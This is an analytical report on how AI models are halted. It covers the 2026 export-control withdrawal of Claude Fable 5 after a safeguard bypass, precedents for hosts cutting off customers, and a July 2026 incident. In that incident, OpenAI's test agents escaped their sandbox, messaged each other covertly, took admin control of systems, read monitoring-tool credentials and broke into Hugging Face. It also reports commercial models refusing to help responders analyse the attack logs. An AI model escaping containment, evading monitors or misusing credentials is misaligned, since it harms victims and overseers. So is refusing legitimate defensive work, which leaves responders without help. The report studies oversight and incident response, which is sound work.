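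Google had offered Fable 5 on its cloud since launch day, as *Claude Fable 5* (Gerstenhaber, 2026) announced. Neither Google nor Microsoft seems to have published what time the model became unavailable on Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry. It must have become unavailable on both, because Anthropic later promised to "re-enable" it there. GitHub, a coding service owned by Microsoft, added a note to its launch announcement saying that it had suspended Fable 5 in all its Copilot products. The note is dated 12 June but gives no time (GitHub, 2026).

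Companies that resell access to models took longer to react. GitLab, another coding service, posted a notice at 11:53 pm. Twenty minutes later it warned that Fable 5 was still in its menu, and it finished deploying a fix by 3:22 am, according to Pingoru's *Claude Fable is not available through GitLab.com* (2026). Pingoru's *AI Gateway* (2026) records that Netlify, which hosts websites, reported failing requests at 4:25 am. Vercel's *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway* gives no time.

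The model stopped working despite these delays. GitLab's customers could select Fable 5 from the menu but got an error, according to GitLab's *Duo* (2026). A reseller that only passes requests along cannot provide a model once the operator serving it stops responding, even if the reseller itself has done nothing to withdraw it.

### What stopped and what kept going

Programs using Fable 5 lost it partway through their tasks. In *Fable 5*, a programmer whose work "simply stopped" describes checking for a bad setting and an expired password, then assuming Anthropic had an ordinary outage. Willison's test shows that such programs received error 404, the code web servers use for a missing page. The greetings he sent were too short to show whether Anthropic let longer replies finish.

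The agents' own programs were still running, and some would have sent the same task to a different model. Anthropic's error message recommended one, which helped customers because the government objected only to the two newest models. But if the freight company's agent had been cancelling bookings that night, and its program was set to fall back on Opus 4.8, the agent might have paused for a few seconds and then continued cancelling them.

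The other Claude models stayed available everywhere. Virtualization Review's *As Mythos & Fable Flounder from Feds, Claude Flies on Foundry* (2026) reported that Microsoft moved its Claude service in Foundry to general release on 29 June, while Fable 5 was still withdrawn. This is good evidence that developers and clouds can remove one model without disrupting the others.

Neither Anthropic nor AWS reported deleting any weights, and the letter included no request to do so. Because this was a revocation, both companies presumably kept working copies and could have restarted the model at any time if the law had allowed it. If the weights themselves had been dangerous, someone would also have had to consider locking or deleting those copies.

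"All regions" probably meant only a few. On 10 June, the Japanese consultancy Classmethod had found Fable 5 in only two Bedrock regions, Northern Virginia and Stockholm (*Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock*, 2026). Customers had also had just three days to build the model into their systems. A model that had been on sale for a year would be harder to find and remove, and its withdrawal would hurt more businesses.

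### How the models came back

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington over the weekend, but by Tuesday 16 June the talks had stalled. Lutnick first eased the controls on 26 June, when he allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5. The exemption covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's. The controls on Fable 5 stayed in place, and Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reported that more than 100 American companies and federal agencies were on the list.

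This solved the problem that had forced the total halt, because Anthropic can check which organisation holds an account far more easily than it can check a user's passport. Many of the approved organisations run or defend critical infrastructure, and they had spent two weeks without a tool for finding flaws in their own software. A list agreed in advance might have prevented that interruption, though it would not have helped the much larger number of Fable 5 users outside those organisations.

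On 30 June, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence for either model, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic planned to restore Fable 5 on its own services the next day and on AWS, Google Cloud and Foundry "as quickly as possible". Classmethod got an answer from Fable 5 on AWS's Bedrock at 2:50 am Eastern on 1 July, and GitHub announced the model's return to Copilot the same day. Google Cloud and Foundry followed soon afterwards.

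| Service | Notice of withdrawal (Eastern time) | Evidence of the actual cut-off | Return of Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own service | 12 June, 8:50 pm | One customer's requests failed from 9:59 pm | 1 July |
| Amazon Bedrock | 12 June, 9:26 pm | No published time | Answering by 2:50 am on 1 July |
| Google Cloud | No published time | No published time | Soon after 1 July |
| Microsoft Foundry | No published time | No published time | Soon after 1 July |
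| GitHub Copilot | 12 June, hour not given | No published time | 1 July |
| GitLab | 12 June, 11:53 pm | Requests already failing | No published time |
| Netlify | 13 June, 4:25 am | Requests already failing | No published time |

Status pages are a poor guide to whether a model is running. Fable 5 was still off when GitLab marked its incident "resolved" at 3:56 am on 13 June and when Netlify did the same two days later. Both companies meant that their own systems had stopped producing errors.

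In Classmethod's test, access to Fable 5 also depended on the route. The model had returned in five Bedrock regions, and requests through the American cross-region route worked. Requests through the global route failed, and Bedrock's Mantle endpoint returned a message that the model did not exist. Anyone testing only that endpoint would have concluded that AWS was still blocking Fable 5. That mistake would be more serious during a halt, because the model could still be reachable by another route. Whoever confirms a halt should therefore send a test request through every endpoint and region.

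The model came back with a new safety classifier. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time, but also flags harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic could fix the weakness in under three weeks because it was in the safeguards around the model, whereas a fault in the weights might have required further training.

### A minor finding or a serious threat

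Anthropic maintained throughout that the finding was minor. On 12 June it said the technique had revealed a few simple, previously known software flaws that other companies' models could also find. It later tested this claim and found that every model it tried, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the most worrying result in Amazon's report, a demonstration of how to exploit one flaw. Katie Moussouris, who heads the security company Luta Security, read the report at Anthropic's invitation and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it.

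The government was less specific. Officials told Anthropic that the bypass unlocked dangerous capabilities, and one told Axios that no other model on the market had reached the level of Mythos. On that view, a small flaw in Fable 5's safeguards matters more than the same flaw in a weaker model because it exposes more dangerous capabilities. Officials also objected to Anthropic's attitude. A source familiar with the government's thinking said there would have been no order if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

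Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, defended the decision before a House committee in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. He acknowledged that other departments had not reviewed the order and said that the rules did not require such a review. Asked who had done the analysis, he named the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in his department. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers have since tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong.

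Anthropic has the better evidence about the finding. It had reason to play the problem down because it was preparing to sell shares, but it named the models that matched Fable 5, so others can check. The government has published no assessment. It may have had other reasons for acting, since the National Security Agency was already pushing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite. Semafor reported that officials suspected a group linked to China of using the bypass, but could not establish what evidence they had.

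The companies and the government had no agreed way to judge how serious a bypass was, and Anthropic has since begun drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The halt did not depend on who was right, because Anthropic carried out the order within five hours even though it believed the order was a mistake.

### Amazon's part, and the halt it did not attempt

Amazon had invested $13 billion in Anthropic and pledged up to $20 billion more, subject to commercial milestones. It was also Anthropic's main cloud provider and competed with it for the same business customers, as IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* reports.

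These interests conflict, so they are weak evidence of Amazon's motive. A competitor might welcome the loss of Fable 5, but an investor would not, and a cloud provider would lose sales. Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, not just Anthropic's, and it is unclear whether he expected export controls to follow. Politico's source said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. If so, Jassy was responding to a request. Anthropic has not publicly accused Amazon of bad faith.

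Amazon's researchers found the bypass by testing the model, which a skilled customer could have done without hosting it. None of the published accounts mentions Bedrock's records. Amazon's size and its relationship with Anthropic probably mattered more once it had something to report, because few security researchers can reach the Treasury secretary on the day they ask.

AWS could also have revoked Fable 5 on Bedrock. Jassy thought the finding was serious enough to raise with Bessent on Thursday, but AWS seems to have kept selling the model until Anthropic asked it to stop on Friday evening. AWS had sensible reasons to wait. Removing Fable 5 from Bedrock would have left it running on Anthropic's own service, Google Cloud and Foundry, and Amazon would have faced angry customers and perhaps a claim from Anthropic. Telling Anthropic and then the government led to a halt on every cloud, which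 AWS could not have achieved alone.

The halt worked because everyone involved cooperated. Anthropic had no login that let it remove Fable 5 from Bedrock, but AWS removed the model at Anthropic's request on a Friday night. The two companies already knew each other well, and a public government order protected them both. The order did not come in an email from a stranger. No copy of Fable 5 is known to have been in an isolated deployment, where the customer would also have had to agree to the halt. If Anthropic had kept Fable 5 running while it fought the order in court, AWS would have had to choose between the government and its own customer, Anthropic, possibly without a letter addressed to AWS.

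## When hosts have cut off customers on their own decision

AWS left Fable 5 running on Bedrock until Anthropic asked it to stop. AWS and other internet infrastructure companies have acted faster against other customers. Seven well-documented cases involve five websites, an oil refiner and a military unit. None was an AI developer, but the cases are good evidence of what makes a host act, how long it takes, and whether the customer stays offline.

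| Case | Stated ground | Notice | Time offline | Where the customer went | Reversal or lawsuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS and WikiLeaks, December 2010 | WikiLeaks did not own the documents, and publishing them could injure people | None reported | Several hours | Back to its Swedish host | None known |
| Cloudflare and the Daily Stormer, August 2017 | Cloudflare's sole discretion, after the site claimed its secret support | None reported | Briefly | A Cloudflare competitor | None known |
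| Cloudflare and 8chan, August 2019 | A "lawless" site connected with several mass shootings | Until midnight the same day | About three months, apart from a brief return | Epik, then a relaunch as 8kun | None known |
| AWS and Parler, January 2021 | Failure to remove posts that encouraged violence | Less than two days | Five weeks | SkySilk | A judge refused to restore service; Parler later sued for damages |
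| Cloudflare and Kiwi Farms, September 2022 | An immediate threat to human life | None reported | No reliable figure | Other providers | None known |
| Microsoft and Nayara Energy, July 2025 | European Union sanctions | None, according to Nayara | Two to eight days | Rediff, for email | Microsoft restored service after Nayara went to court |
| Microsoft and an Israeli military unit, September 2025 | A ban on mass surveillance of civilians | A public review began six weeks earlier | Some data still blocked a year later | Reportedly planned to use AWS | None known |

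### Websites that came back

WikiLeaks began publishing more than 250,000 American diplomatic documents on a Sunday in November 2010. Attackers were flooding its site with traffic, so it moved from a Swedish host to Amazon's servers. By Wednesday Amazon had removed it. Amazon said later that week that customers had to control the rights to their content and make sure it injured nobody. The company did not believe WikiLeaks could have edited so many documents carefully enough to protect the people named in them, according to AFP's *WikiLeaks accuses 'cowardly' Amazon of lying* (2010).

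Amazon denied that a government inquiry had prompted its decision to stop hosting WikiLeaks. But eWeek's *WikiLeaks No Longer on Amazon EC2, Returns to Swedish Hosting Service* (2010) reports that the staff of Joe Lieberman, who chaired the Senate's homeland security committee, had questioned the company the day before. Lieberman then urged every other company hosting WikiLeaks to drop it, in a statement that PBS published. WikiLeaks may have breached Amazon's terms, but the timing suggests that the staff's questions at least led Amazon to look for a breach.

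WikiLeaks was back online within hours on the servers of its old Swedish host, Bahnhof, according to CBS News. Besides Amazon, it had also been using a French company, which owned two of the three addresses serving the diplomatic documents, eWeek notes. When an American firm withdrew the site's domain name the next day, WikiLeaks returned with a Swiss one.

Cloudflare's three cases are slightly different because it did not store the sites. It passes visitors' requests to a site's own servers and filters out attacks. Without that protection, an unpopular site may not stay online for long. In August 2017 Cloudflare withdrew this service from the Daily Stormer, a neo-Nazi site. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, explained in *Why We Terminated Daily Stormer* that the company's terms let it drop anyone at its sole discretion, and that the tipping point came when the site claimed Cloudflare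 secretly supported it. He also called the decision dangerous. The first people to demand it had been hackers who wanted to attack the site without Cloudflare blocking them.

The Daily Stormer soon found another company to protect its site. Two years later, Cloudflare dropped the forum 8chan after the suspect in a mass shooting in El Paso appeared to have posted a manifesto there. Prince wrote in *Terminating Service for 8Chan* that this solved Cloudflare's problem but not the internet's, and he predicted that 8chan would also find another provider.

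He was only partly right. A company called Epik briefly brought 8chan back, but Epik leased its servers from another company, Voxility, which then refused to do business with it. By Monday afternoon both 8chan and the Daily Stormer were down, according to OPB. 8chan's owner launched its replacement, 8kun, in November, according to the university research centre CREST. Voxility had no contract with 8chan, but it owned the servers and could put pressure on Epik. The landlord of an AI data centre could do much the same to a cloud provider, but, as with Epik, other customers would lose their service too.

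Cloudflare's September 2022 block of Kiwi Farms, a forum whose users harassed people, is the case most like an emergency halt. Only days earlier, the company had publicly defended its policy of protecting even revolting sites. In the 48 hours before the block, threats on the forum escalated until Cloudflare believed someone's life was in immediate danger. It had reported the threats to police in several jurisdictions, but the threats were escalating faster than the police were responding. Prince complained in *Blocking Kiwifarms* that infrastructure companies had no fast way to get a decision from legal authorities in an emergency, so Cloudflare had to decide alone. He expected the forum to find other providers, and it eventually did.

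### Parler and the contract

Parler is the only one of the seven customers whose attempt to reverse the cut-off led to a reasoned judgment. The social network, which removed as few posts as possible, had rented servers from AWS since 2018. In November 2020, AWS began to receive complaints about posts on Parler that encouraged violence. Over several weeks it sent Parler 98 examples, some of which Parler removed, though not always quickly. On 6 January 2021, supporters of President Trump attacked the Capitol. Many new users joined Parler, which later admitted to a backlog of 26,000 posts that might have encouraged violence.

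On Saturday 9 January, AWS warned Parler that it would suspend the service at 11:59 pm Pacific time on Sunday. It wrote that Parler could not comply with its terms and posed "a very real risk to public safety". Parler had planned to moderate posts with volunteers, but AWS did not find this sufficient. In the same notice, reproduced in Amazon Web Services' *Response to Congress Letter re Parler Suspension* (2021), AWS promised to preserve Parler's data and help it move to other servers. The site went offline on Sunday night.

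Parler sued on Monday and asked a federal court to order AWS to restore the service while the case continued. Judge Barbara Rothstein refused ten days later in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2021). Parler relied on a clause of the contract that let either party terminate if the other had committed a material breach and failed to fix it within 30 days. But another clause let AWS terminate immediately, by giving notice, whenever it had the right to suspend, and a breach by the customer gave it that right. Parler did not deny that its users' posts broke AWS's rules, so the judge thought it unlikely to win, whether AWS had suspended the account or terminated it.

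Parler also accused AWS of conspiring with Twitter, Parler's competitor, and of interfering with Parler's business. The judge found no evidence that AWS and Twitter had acted together. Parler argued that AWS punished it for posts like those AWS tolerated on Twitter, but AWS did not yet host Twitter's main service, so it could not have taken that service offline. Freedom of speech was not at issue because the First Amendment binds governments, not private companies.

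To get this kind of order, a claimant normally has to show that it will probably win, that it will probably suffer harm that money cannot repair, that the balance of hardship favours it, and that the order would serve the public interest. Parler said it faced extinction. The judge accepted that such harm might be irreparable, but Parler had conceded that damages could make up for much of it. She also accepted that Parler might suffer the greater financial loss, but she weighed this against the risk of violence. The same kind of posts would return if AWS had to restore the site before Parler had a working moderation system, and she rejected any suggestion that the public interest favoured that.

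The ruling helps hosts that act under standard terms, but it is narrow. The judge ruled before either side had obtained evidence from the other, and she decided only whether AWS had to restore service while the case continued. She did not dismiss Parler's claims. In March Parler dropped the case and sued in state court, according to The Hill's *Parler drops federal lawsuit against Amazon, files in state court*. The new suit sought damages rather than restored service, MyNorthwest reports. It moved to federal court, and Rothstein later sent it back to state court, according to The Chronicle.

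A developer would probably contest the point that Parler conceded. If AWS suspended a developer because its model had broken into a port's computers, the developer could argue that its customer's program was at fault, or that the customer had permission to use the password. The judge would have to weigh technical evidence that might take weeks to collect. The contract could also favor the developer. CoreWeave's agreement with OpenAI gives the host no right to suspend service even for unlawful use, so a company with those terms could have made the argument that Parler lost.

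Accounts differ on who made the decision. AWS told Congress that its Trust & Safety team had followed the usual process and that company leaders had not made the decision outside it. But according to TechCentral, a person familiar with earlier cases told Bloomberg that decisions to cut off customers like Parler always involved the head of AWS, then Andy Jassy. Both accounts could be true if the usual process includes the head of AWS. In that case, an urgent request to halt a model would probably have to go to senior leaders too.

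Amazon Web Services (AWS) rarely cuts off customers over content. It has millions of customers, but in 2020 it took action over prohibited content on only about 75 accounts, not counting cases of spam, malware and phishing. AWS also reported that it had not terminated any customer over content since 2017, because it prefers to disable only the resources that make the material public. It said it had done this with Parler, although it had threatened in its notice to suspend the whole account.

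Parler had trouble finding a new host. It said it had tried six other providers, and in late January it had only a bare page that relied on a Russian-owned service, according to Rosenblatt (2021). Turton (2021) reported in *Parler Is Back Online, Running On Cloud Hosting Provider SkySilk* that it returned on 15 February using SkySilk, a Los Angeles cloud company. Users could no longer see their older posts, according to SiliconANGLE's *Right-leaning social network Parler is back online after finding new web host* (2021).

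### Microsoft's two suspensions in 2025

On 18 July 2025, the European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft. Microsoft then cut off Nayara's email, Teams messaging and other services, although Nayara had paid for them and no Indian law required the cut-off. Nayara asked the Delhi High Court for an urgent order. The court issued notice to Microsoft on 28 July, and Microsoft restored the services before the next hearing, on 30 July.

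The length of the interruption is uncertain. Rediff (2025) dates the cut-off to Monday 28 July, which would mean the interruption lasted two days. Outlook Business' *Microsoft Suspends Services to Russia-Backed Nayara, Firm Turns to India's Rediff* cites Reuters' sources, who put the cut-off on a Tuesday, apparently 22 July, which would mean about eight days. The earlier date is more plausible because Nayara needed time to prepare its petition.

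The judge did not rule on whether Microsoft had the right to suspend Nayara's services, although Nayara announced that the court had disposed of the petition in its favour. *Nayara Energy withdraws plea against Microsoft after services restored* (Thyagarajan, 2025) reports that he let Nayara withdraw the case because the services were back, and left it free to return to court if the problem recurred. The case shows how quickly a customer can sue in its own country after a host cuts it off because of another jurisdiction's rules. A customer that moves to a new provider may also have to leave data behind. Rediff, an Indian internet company, gave Nayara's staff new email accounts but could not retrieve their old messages from Microsoft.

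Microsoft's second suspension followed a report in The Guardian on 6 August 2025 that an Israeli military unit was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud, to store recordings of phone calls it had collected through mass surveillance of Palestinian civilians. Microsoft's terms prohibited this. On 15 August, Microsoft (2025) announced a review by an outside law firm, Covington & Burling.

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wrote in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company does not read customers' content in this kind of investigation, so the investigators did not look at the recordings. They searched Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents and messages instead, and found support for parts of The Guardian's article, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. In late September, about seven weeks after the article, Microsoft disabled specific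 subscriptions but continued its cybersecurity work for Israel. Smith thanked The Guardian, whose sources knew things that Microsoft could not find out without breaking its privacy promises.

The unit, known as Unit 8200, seems to have moved its archive before the cut-off. According to a Guardian extract published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the data left the Netherlands within days of the first article, and the unit planned to transfer it to AWS. The unit had seven weeks between the article and the cut-off to move its data.

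The move may have been incomplete. The Yeshiva World's *EVIDENCE AT RISK* cites a document from Shin Bet, Israel's security service, stating that Israeli authorities have been unable to reach some original recordings since Microsoft's block. American prosecutors want to use copies of six of these recordings against a man accused of taking part in the 7 October 2023 attacks. His lawyers are challenging the copies' authenticity, and by mid-October 2026 nobody had reported a ruling. A host that halts an AI agent could create the same problem if the only complete record of what the agent did is in the locked account. The host should give investigators a way to reach the logs before it cuts anyone off.

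### Models taken off Hugging Face

Hosting platforms have also removed AI models. Most of these removals were on Hugging Face, a website where people publish model files for others to download. In 2022 the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher uploaded GPT-4chan, a language model he had trained on posts from a notoriously abusive forum. Hugging Face first restricted access and then disabled downloads. People who already had the files kept them, and copies continued to circulate on other sites.

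Hugging Face has also removed files that attack the computers of people who open them. Some older formats for storing weights can carry ordinary code, which runs as soon as someone loads the model. In early 2025 the security company ReversingLabs reported two models containing malicious code of this kind, and Hugging Face took them down within a day. This protected people who had not yet downloaded the files, but anyone who had already loaded one still had to clean an infected computer. The danger was in code packed alongside the weights, so these removals are little evidence of how a platform would deal with a model that behaves badly when it runs.

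Models removed from one platform can also reappear on another. In 2025, Civitai, a site for sharing image generators, banned models made to imitate real people. Users then moved more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media.

Hugging Face could stop distributing all these files, but it could not recall copies already downloaded. Fable 5's users had no copies, so they lost the model when AWS and Anthropic revoked access.

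### Moving a website and moving a model

A website needs little more than ordinary servers, which thousands of companies rent out, so WikiLeaks was able to change hosts in an afternoon. A frontier model needs specialised processors with enough memory for its weights, and a service with millions of users needs thousands of these at once. A developer that lost its only large host would find most of the world's suitable chips already taken, even if every other cloud provider wanted its business. A large AI service could therefore be down for longer than Parler, which was offline for five weeks because it was unpopular.

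That makes a host's cut-off much more effective against a commercial AI service than against a website. It is less effective against a single copy of a model. The weights are easy to move, since a one-terabyte file takes less than 15 minutes to transfer at ten gigabits a second. Running one copy may take only a server or a small group of them, which is a modest order for a cloud provider. If the danger is one agent with a stolen password rather than a large service, a shortage of chips may not keep it offline.

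A developer with several hosts, such as Anthropic, is also better prepared to lose one than Parler was. Its position is more like that of WikiLeaks, which already had documents on French servers when Amazon dropped it.

### What a host can judge for itself

AWS could read Parler's posts on Parler's public website. TechCentral reports that when AWS suspends a customer, it justifies the decision with public material such as screenshots, not with data stored on its servers. Many of the posts clearly broke AWS's rules, even to someone who knew little about Parler.

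The host of a model usually has no such evidence. Its position is closer to Microsoft's in the Israeli case, where the company could see storage bills but not phone calls, and had to rely on journalists for the rest. A host may also have much less time, since Microsoft had seven weeks and the freight company's agent emptied a ship in an afternoon. A host that promises not to read its customers' data needs some other source of evidence that it is prepared to trust quickly, such as the port operator's login records or a warning from the developer.

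Bedrock is an exception for models such as Claude Fable 5, because AWS keeps the conversations and can examine them. But a conversation can be harder to judge than a post. A reviewer knows at once that a post calling for a politician's murder breaks the rules, but if a conversation shows that an agent logged in to a port's computers with a password from an old email, the reviewer has to find out whether the port had given permission.

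Cloudflare expects companies that select and organise content to moderate it, but treats basic infrastructure companies differently because they merely support other people's services. This distinction fits model hosts fairly well. A firm that rents bare servers to a developer is an infrastructure company in this sense. AWS has a weaker claim to that role on Bedrock, because it chooses which models to offer, runs them and answers the requests.

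### Pressure and large customers

Hosts often deny that they acted because of public pressure, and it is hard to prove otherwise. Amazon denied it after cutting off WikiLeaks. Prince wrote that Cloudflare was not acting directly because of the campaign against Kiwi Farms, though he acknowledged that the forum's users had become more aggressive in response to it. Microsoft's employees had been protesting for months about its work with the Israeli military, and demonstrators entered Smith's office in late August 2025, according to Ynetnews' *Microsoft changes its human rights policy following review of IDF’s use*. In each case the host could also point to a real breach or danger. Pressure most likely made each host examine a customer it would otherwise have left alone.

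Public pressure on a host depends on people knowing about the harm. The attack on the Capitol was national news when AWS suspended Parler. A model that quietly misuses passwords at ten companies might attract no attention, and its host would have little reason to investigate. A host might also cut off an unpopular developer whose model had done nothing wrong. After Cloudflare dropped the Daily Stormer, Prince worried that the company would find it harder to refuse a government that wanted a site removed, because it had now removed one by choice.

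How much money the host would lose may matter even more. Losing Parler did not threaten Amazon's business, and the forums that Cloudflare dropped were a tiny part of its network. The Israeli defence ministry was a much more important customer, and Microsoft disabled only part of its service. Leading AI developers are far larger customers. Anthropic, for example, has promised Amazon and SpaceX many billions of dollars. A manager at either company who wanted to suspend Anthropic would be proposing to interrupt one of their employer's main sources of income, probably on incomplete evidence and in the first hours of an incident.

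## The July 2026 agent attack on Hugging Face and who stopped it

Unlike the customers that AWS, Cloudflare and Microsoft cut off, OpenAI lost control of an AI model. In July 2026, agents that it was testing on hacking tasks escaped from their isolated test environment, took over an exposed application belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal, and used it as a base to break into Hugging Face. Nobody had told them to do this, so it was misbehaviour rather than misuse.

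OpenAI was the agents' developer, serving operator and owner. It ran the test on its own infrastructure, according to the Hugging Face timeline quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). OpenAI's technical report of 26 August also mentions services rented from a cloud provider, but in its account of the response that provider neither raised an alarm nor switched anything off. Modal hosted only the application that the agents took over, not the model. OpenAI could therefore stop its agents without asking anyone, which should have made the halt easy, but it took more than a week.

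### Two warnings before the attack

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI had turned off the safeguards it uses in its products to see what the models could do without them. The agents were supposed to work separately.

In late May, a team at OpenAI noticed some forbidden internet access and an agent exchanging messages with others through a shared internal service. On Saturday 27 June, a security monitoring tool flagged unusual activity on the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the internal service to exchange messages and reach other machines. The on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run.

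These employees could see the activity, and OpenAI had the right to end its own test. But they were unwilling to act, or perhaps did not understand how serious the activity was. OpenAI does not explain the advice. A hacking test is supposed to produce activity that looks like hacking, so the staff may have taken the alert as a sign that the test was working.

The second warning, which was harder to dismiss, began late on 4 July, when the agents used the internal service so heavily that it crashed. The next day, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt version was online at 01:16 UTC on 6 July, less than five and a half hours after responders opened a security incident.

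OpenAI restarted its hacking evaluations on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again just after midnight UTC on 8 July. The company had repaired the flaw it knew about and reported it to the software's maker, but it was running the same kind of agents on the same kind of task. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not yet grasp the significance of the messages between agents. Responders had seen those messages on 27 June, but what they knew had not reached the people who could have kept the evaluation off.

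### Hugging Face shuts out an unknown attacker

OpenAI dates the first confirmed leak from Hugging Face's production systems to 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July. Several of Hugging Face's security tools produced alerts over the weekend, but nobody escalated them with the right urgency or connected them in time, according to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the security firm noze. In its first public statement, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face credited an AI-assisted system with connecting the signals. Both accounts can be true if the system connected them late.

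Hugging Face's security team then cut the attacker's network access. The last action in the company's reconstruction took place at 14:14 UTC on Monday 13 July. The team also closed the routes the agents had used, replaced stolen credentials and rebuilt the affected machines. Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote a study of the incident, wrote in an article for SANS, a security training organisation, that the rebuilding covered about a third of Hugging Face's infrastructure. Responders started again from clean copies because they could not tell scattered pieces of benchmark code from real malicious software.

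Hugging Face, the victim, made this halt on its own systems, so it needed nobody's permission. The halt ended the intrusion but left the agents running. To stop the model, Hugging Face would have needed to know whose it was. Three days later, it still did not know whether the agents used an open-weight model or a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed. Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement but could not tell them which company to contact.

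Other developers' safeguards also hindered Hugging Face's investigation. Responders wanted AI models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, but the commercial models, which noze identifies as Claude Opus and Fable, refused because the log was full of attack commands. The team switched to running GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, on its own machines, which kept stolen credentials from leaving the company. Still, the refusals came when Hugging Face most needed help. A developer that hopes to hear from the victims of a misbehaving model should have a way to recognise them.

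Hugging Face may not deserve all the credit for ending the attack, because the agents had already slowed down. noze's breakdown of the reconstructed actions lists 7,677 on 11 July, 3,892 on 12 July and 1,130 on 13 July. The rate fell from about 320 an hour on 11 July to about 80 an hour on 13 July, counting only the hours up to the last action. Three outside researchers who studied the agents' records found that a large fraction of two batches of agents had stopped on 12 July, but write that they do not know why (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

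If those runs reached a limit on time or computing, an ordinary setting may have weakened the attack before any person did. The remaining agents were still dangerous, since they copied some of Hugging Face's source code in the first hour of 13 July. But OpenAI found that the longer it let agents work on a task, the more likely they were to join the improvised message board, so a tighter limit on each run might have been an easy way to halt them automatically.

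### What Modal did

Modal's part is the least documented. Modal said the application belonged to a customer, who had put it on the internet without authentication, and that it was built to run code sent by anyone. The agents' code stayed inside that customer's container, the closed space in which Modal runs a customer's program, and no other customers' work was affected. Modal's technology chief gave the same account in Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026). In its statement, Modal did not say when it learned of the misuse, who told it, or whether it shut the application down.

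It is also unclear how Hugging Face reached the application. The company's summary, which Schneier reproduces, says it retrieved some of the agents' logs from there "during our counter-intervention to stop the intrusion". Modal or its customer may have handed the logs over, or Hugging Face's staff may have collected them through the exposed application. Collecting them that way would have been quick but legally risky, since a victim does not automatically have the right to enter somebody else's system. Most of what outsiders know about the attack depends on those logs, so how Hugging Face obtained them matters to anyone who hopes to do the same.

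Modal could presumably have shut down the container at any time, and if its terms are like AWS's, it also had the right to do so. But it seems not to have known that anything was wrong. The application was built to run code from strangers, so the presence of such code was not suspicious in itself.

A warning to Modal could have helped. OpenAI dates the agents' first commands in the container to 08:30 UTC on 9 July, about 44 hours before the first confirmed leak at Hugging Face. If Modal had closed the application in that time, the agents would have lost their base. Hugging Face's timeline, as noze reports it, puts the first commands more than four hours earlier, and Modal's records could probably settle the difference.

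They might have found another one. They were also using an account at a company OpenAI calls Organization 1, after the account's password had leaked onto the internet. On 28 July OpenAI acknowledged a few more cases in which models had used exposed credentials at other services. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI promised to notify those services' owners directly and said it had found nothing else as severe as the attack on Hugging Face.

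Hugging Face's first account made it look as if Modal had also been hacked. Hugging Face corrected this on 29 July, according to Fortune. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports a second correction a day later, which said that an unknown third party had set up the application used as the base for the attack and labelled it CyberGym, the name of a benchmark. More than two weeks after the attack, the public still did not know who owned the application, though Modal would have had an account name and billing details.

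A victim who traces an attack may therefore first reach a host that has never run the model. That host can cut the agents off from its own machines and may have records that help trace the attack further, but it cannot halt the agents themselves.

### How OpenAI found its own agents

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, got in touch to ask whether its data was safe. Neither company knew at the time that OpenAI's agents had carried out the attack.

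Between them, Hugging Face and OpenAI had the means to trace the attack to OpenAI's agents. Hugging Face later told OpenAI that its investigation had turned up the name of one of OpenAI's internal servers, though it is unclear when Hugging Face's staff first noticed the name. OpenAI had records of what its agents had been doing. To match the two companies' records, as Alibaba's researchers did with theirs, someone at one of the companies would have had to suspect a connection.

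OpenAI's next alert came at 12:03 UTC (5:03 a.m. in California) on Sunday 19 July. It was for unusual activity on OpenAI's own research systems, where agents were again gaining control of machines. Nobody yet linked this activity to Hugging Face. Responders began stopping the active ExploitGym runs at 17:37 UTC, 5 hours and 34 minutes after the alert.

OpenAI does not say how many of those hours were spent noticing the alert, understanding it, or finding the right controls. During that time, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. If responders wait for certainty before acting, agents may meanwhile gain access to the tools needed to monitor them.

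The delay was about an hour longer than the time between the government's letter about Claude Fable 5 and when the one customer testing it lost access. This comparison understates OpenAI's delay, because its staff began stopping runs at 17:37 and finished later. However, OpenAI had to work out what was happening, whereas Anthropic was obeying an order.

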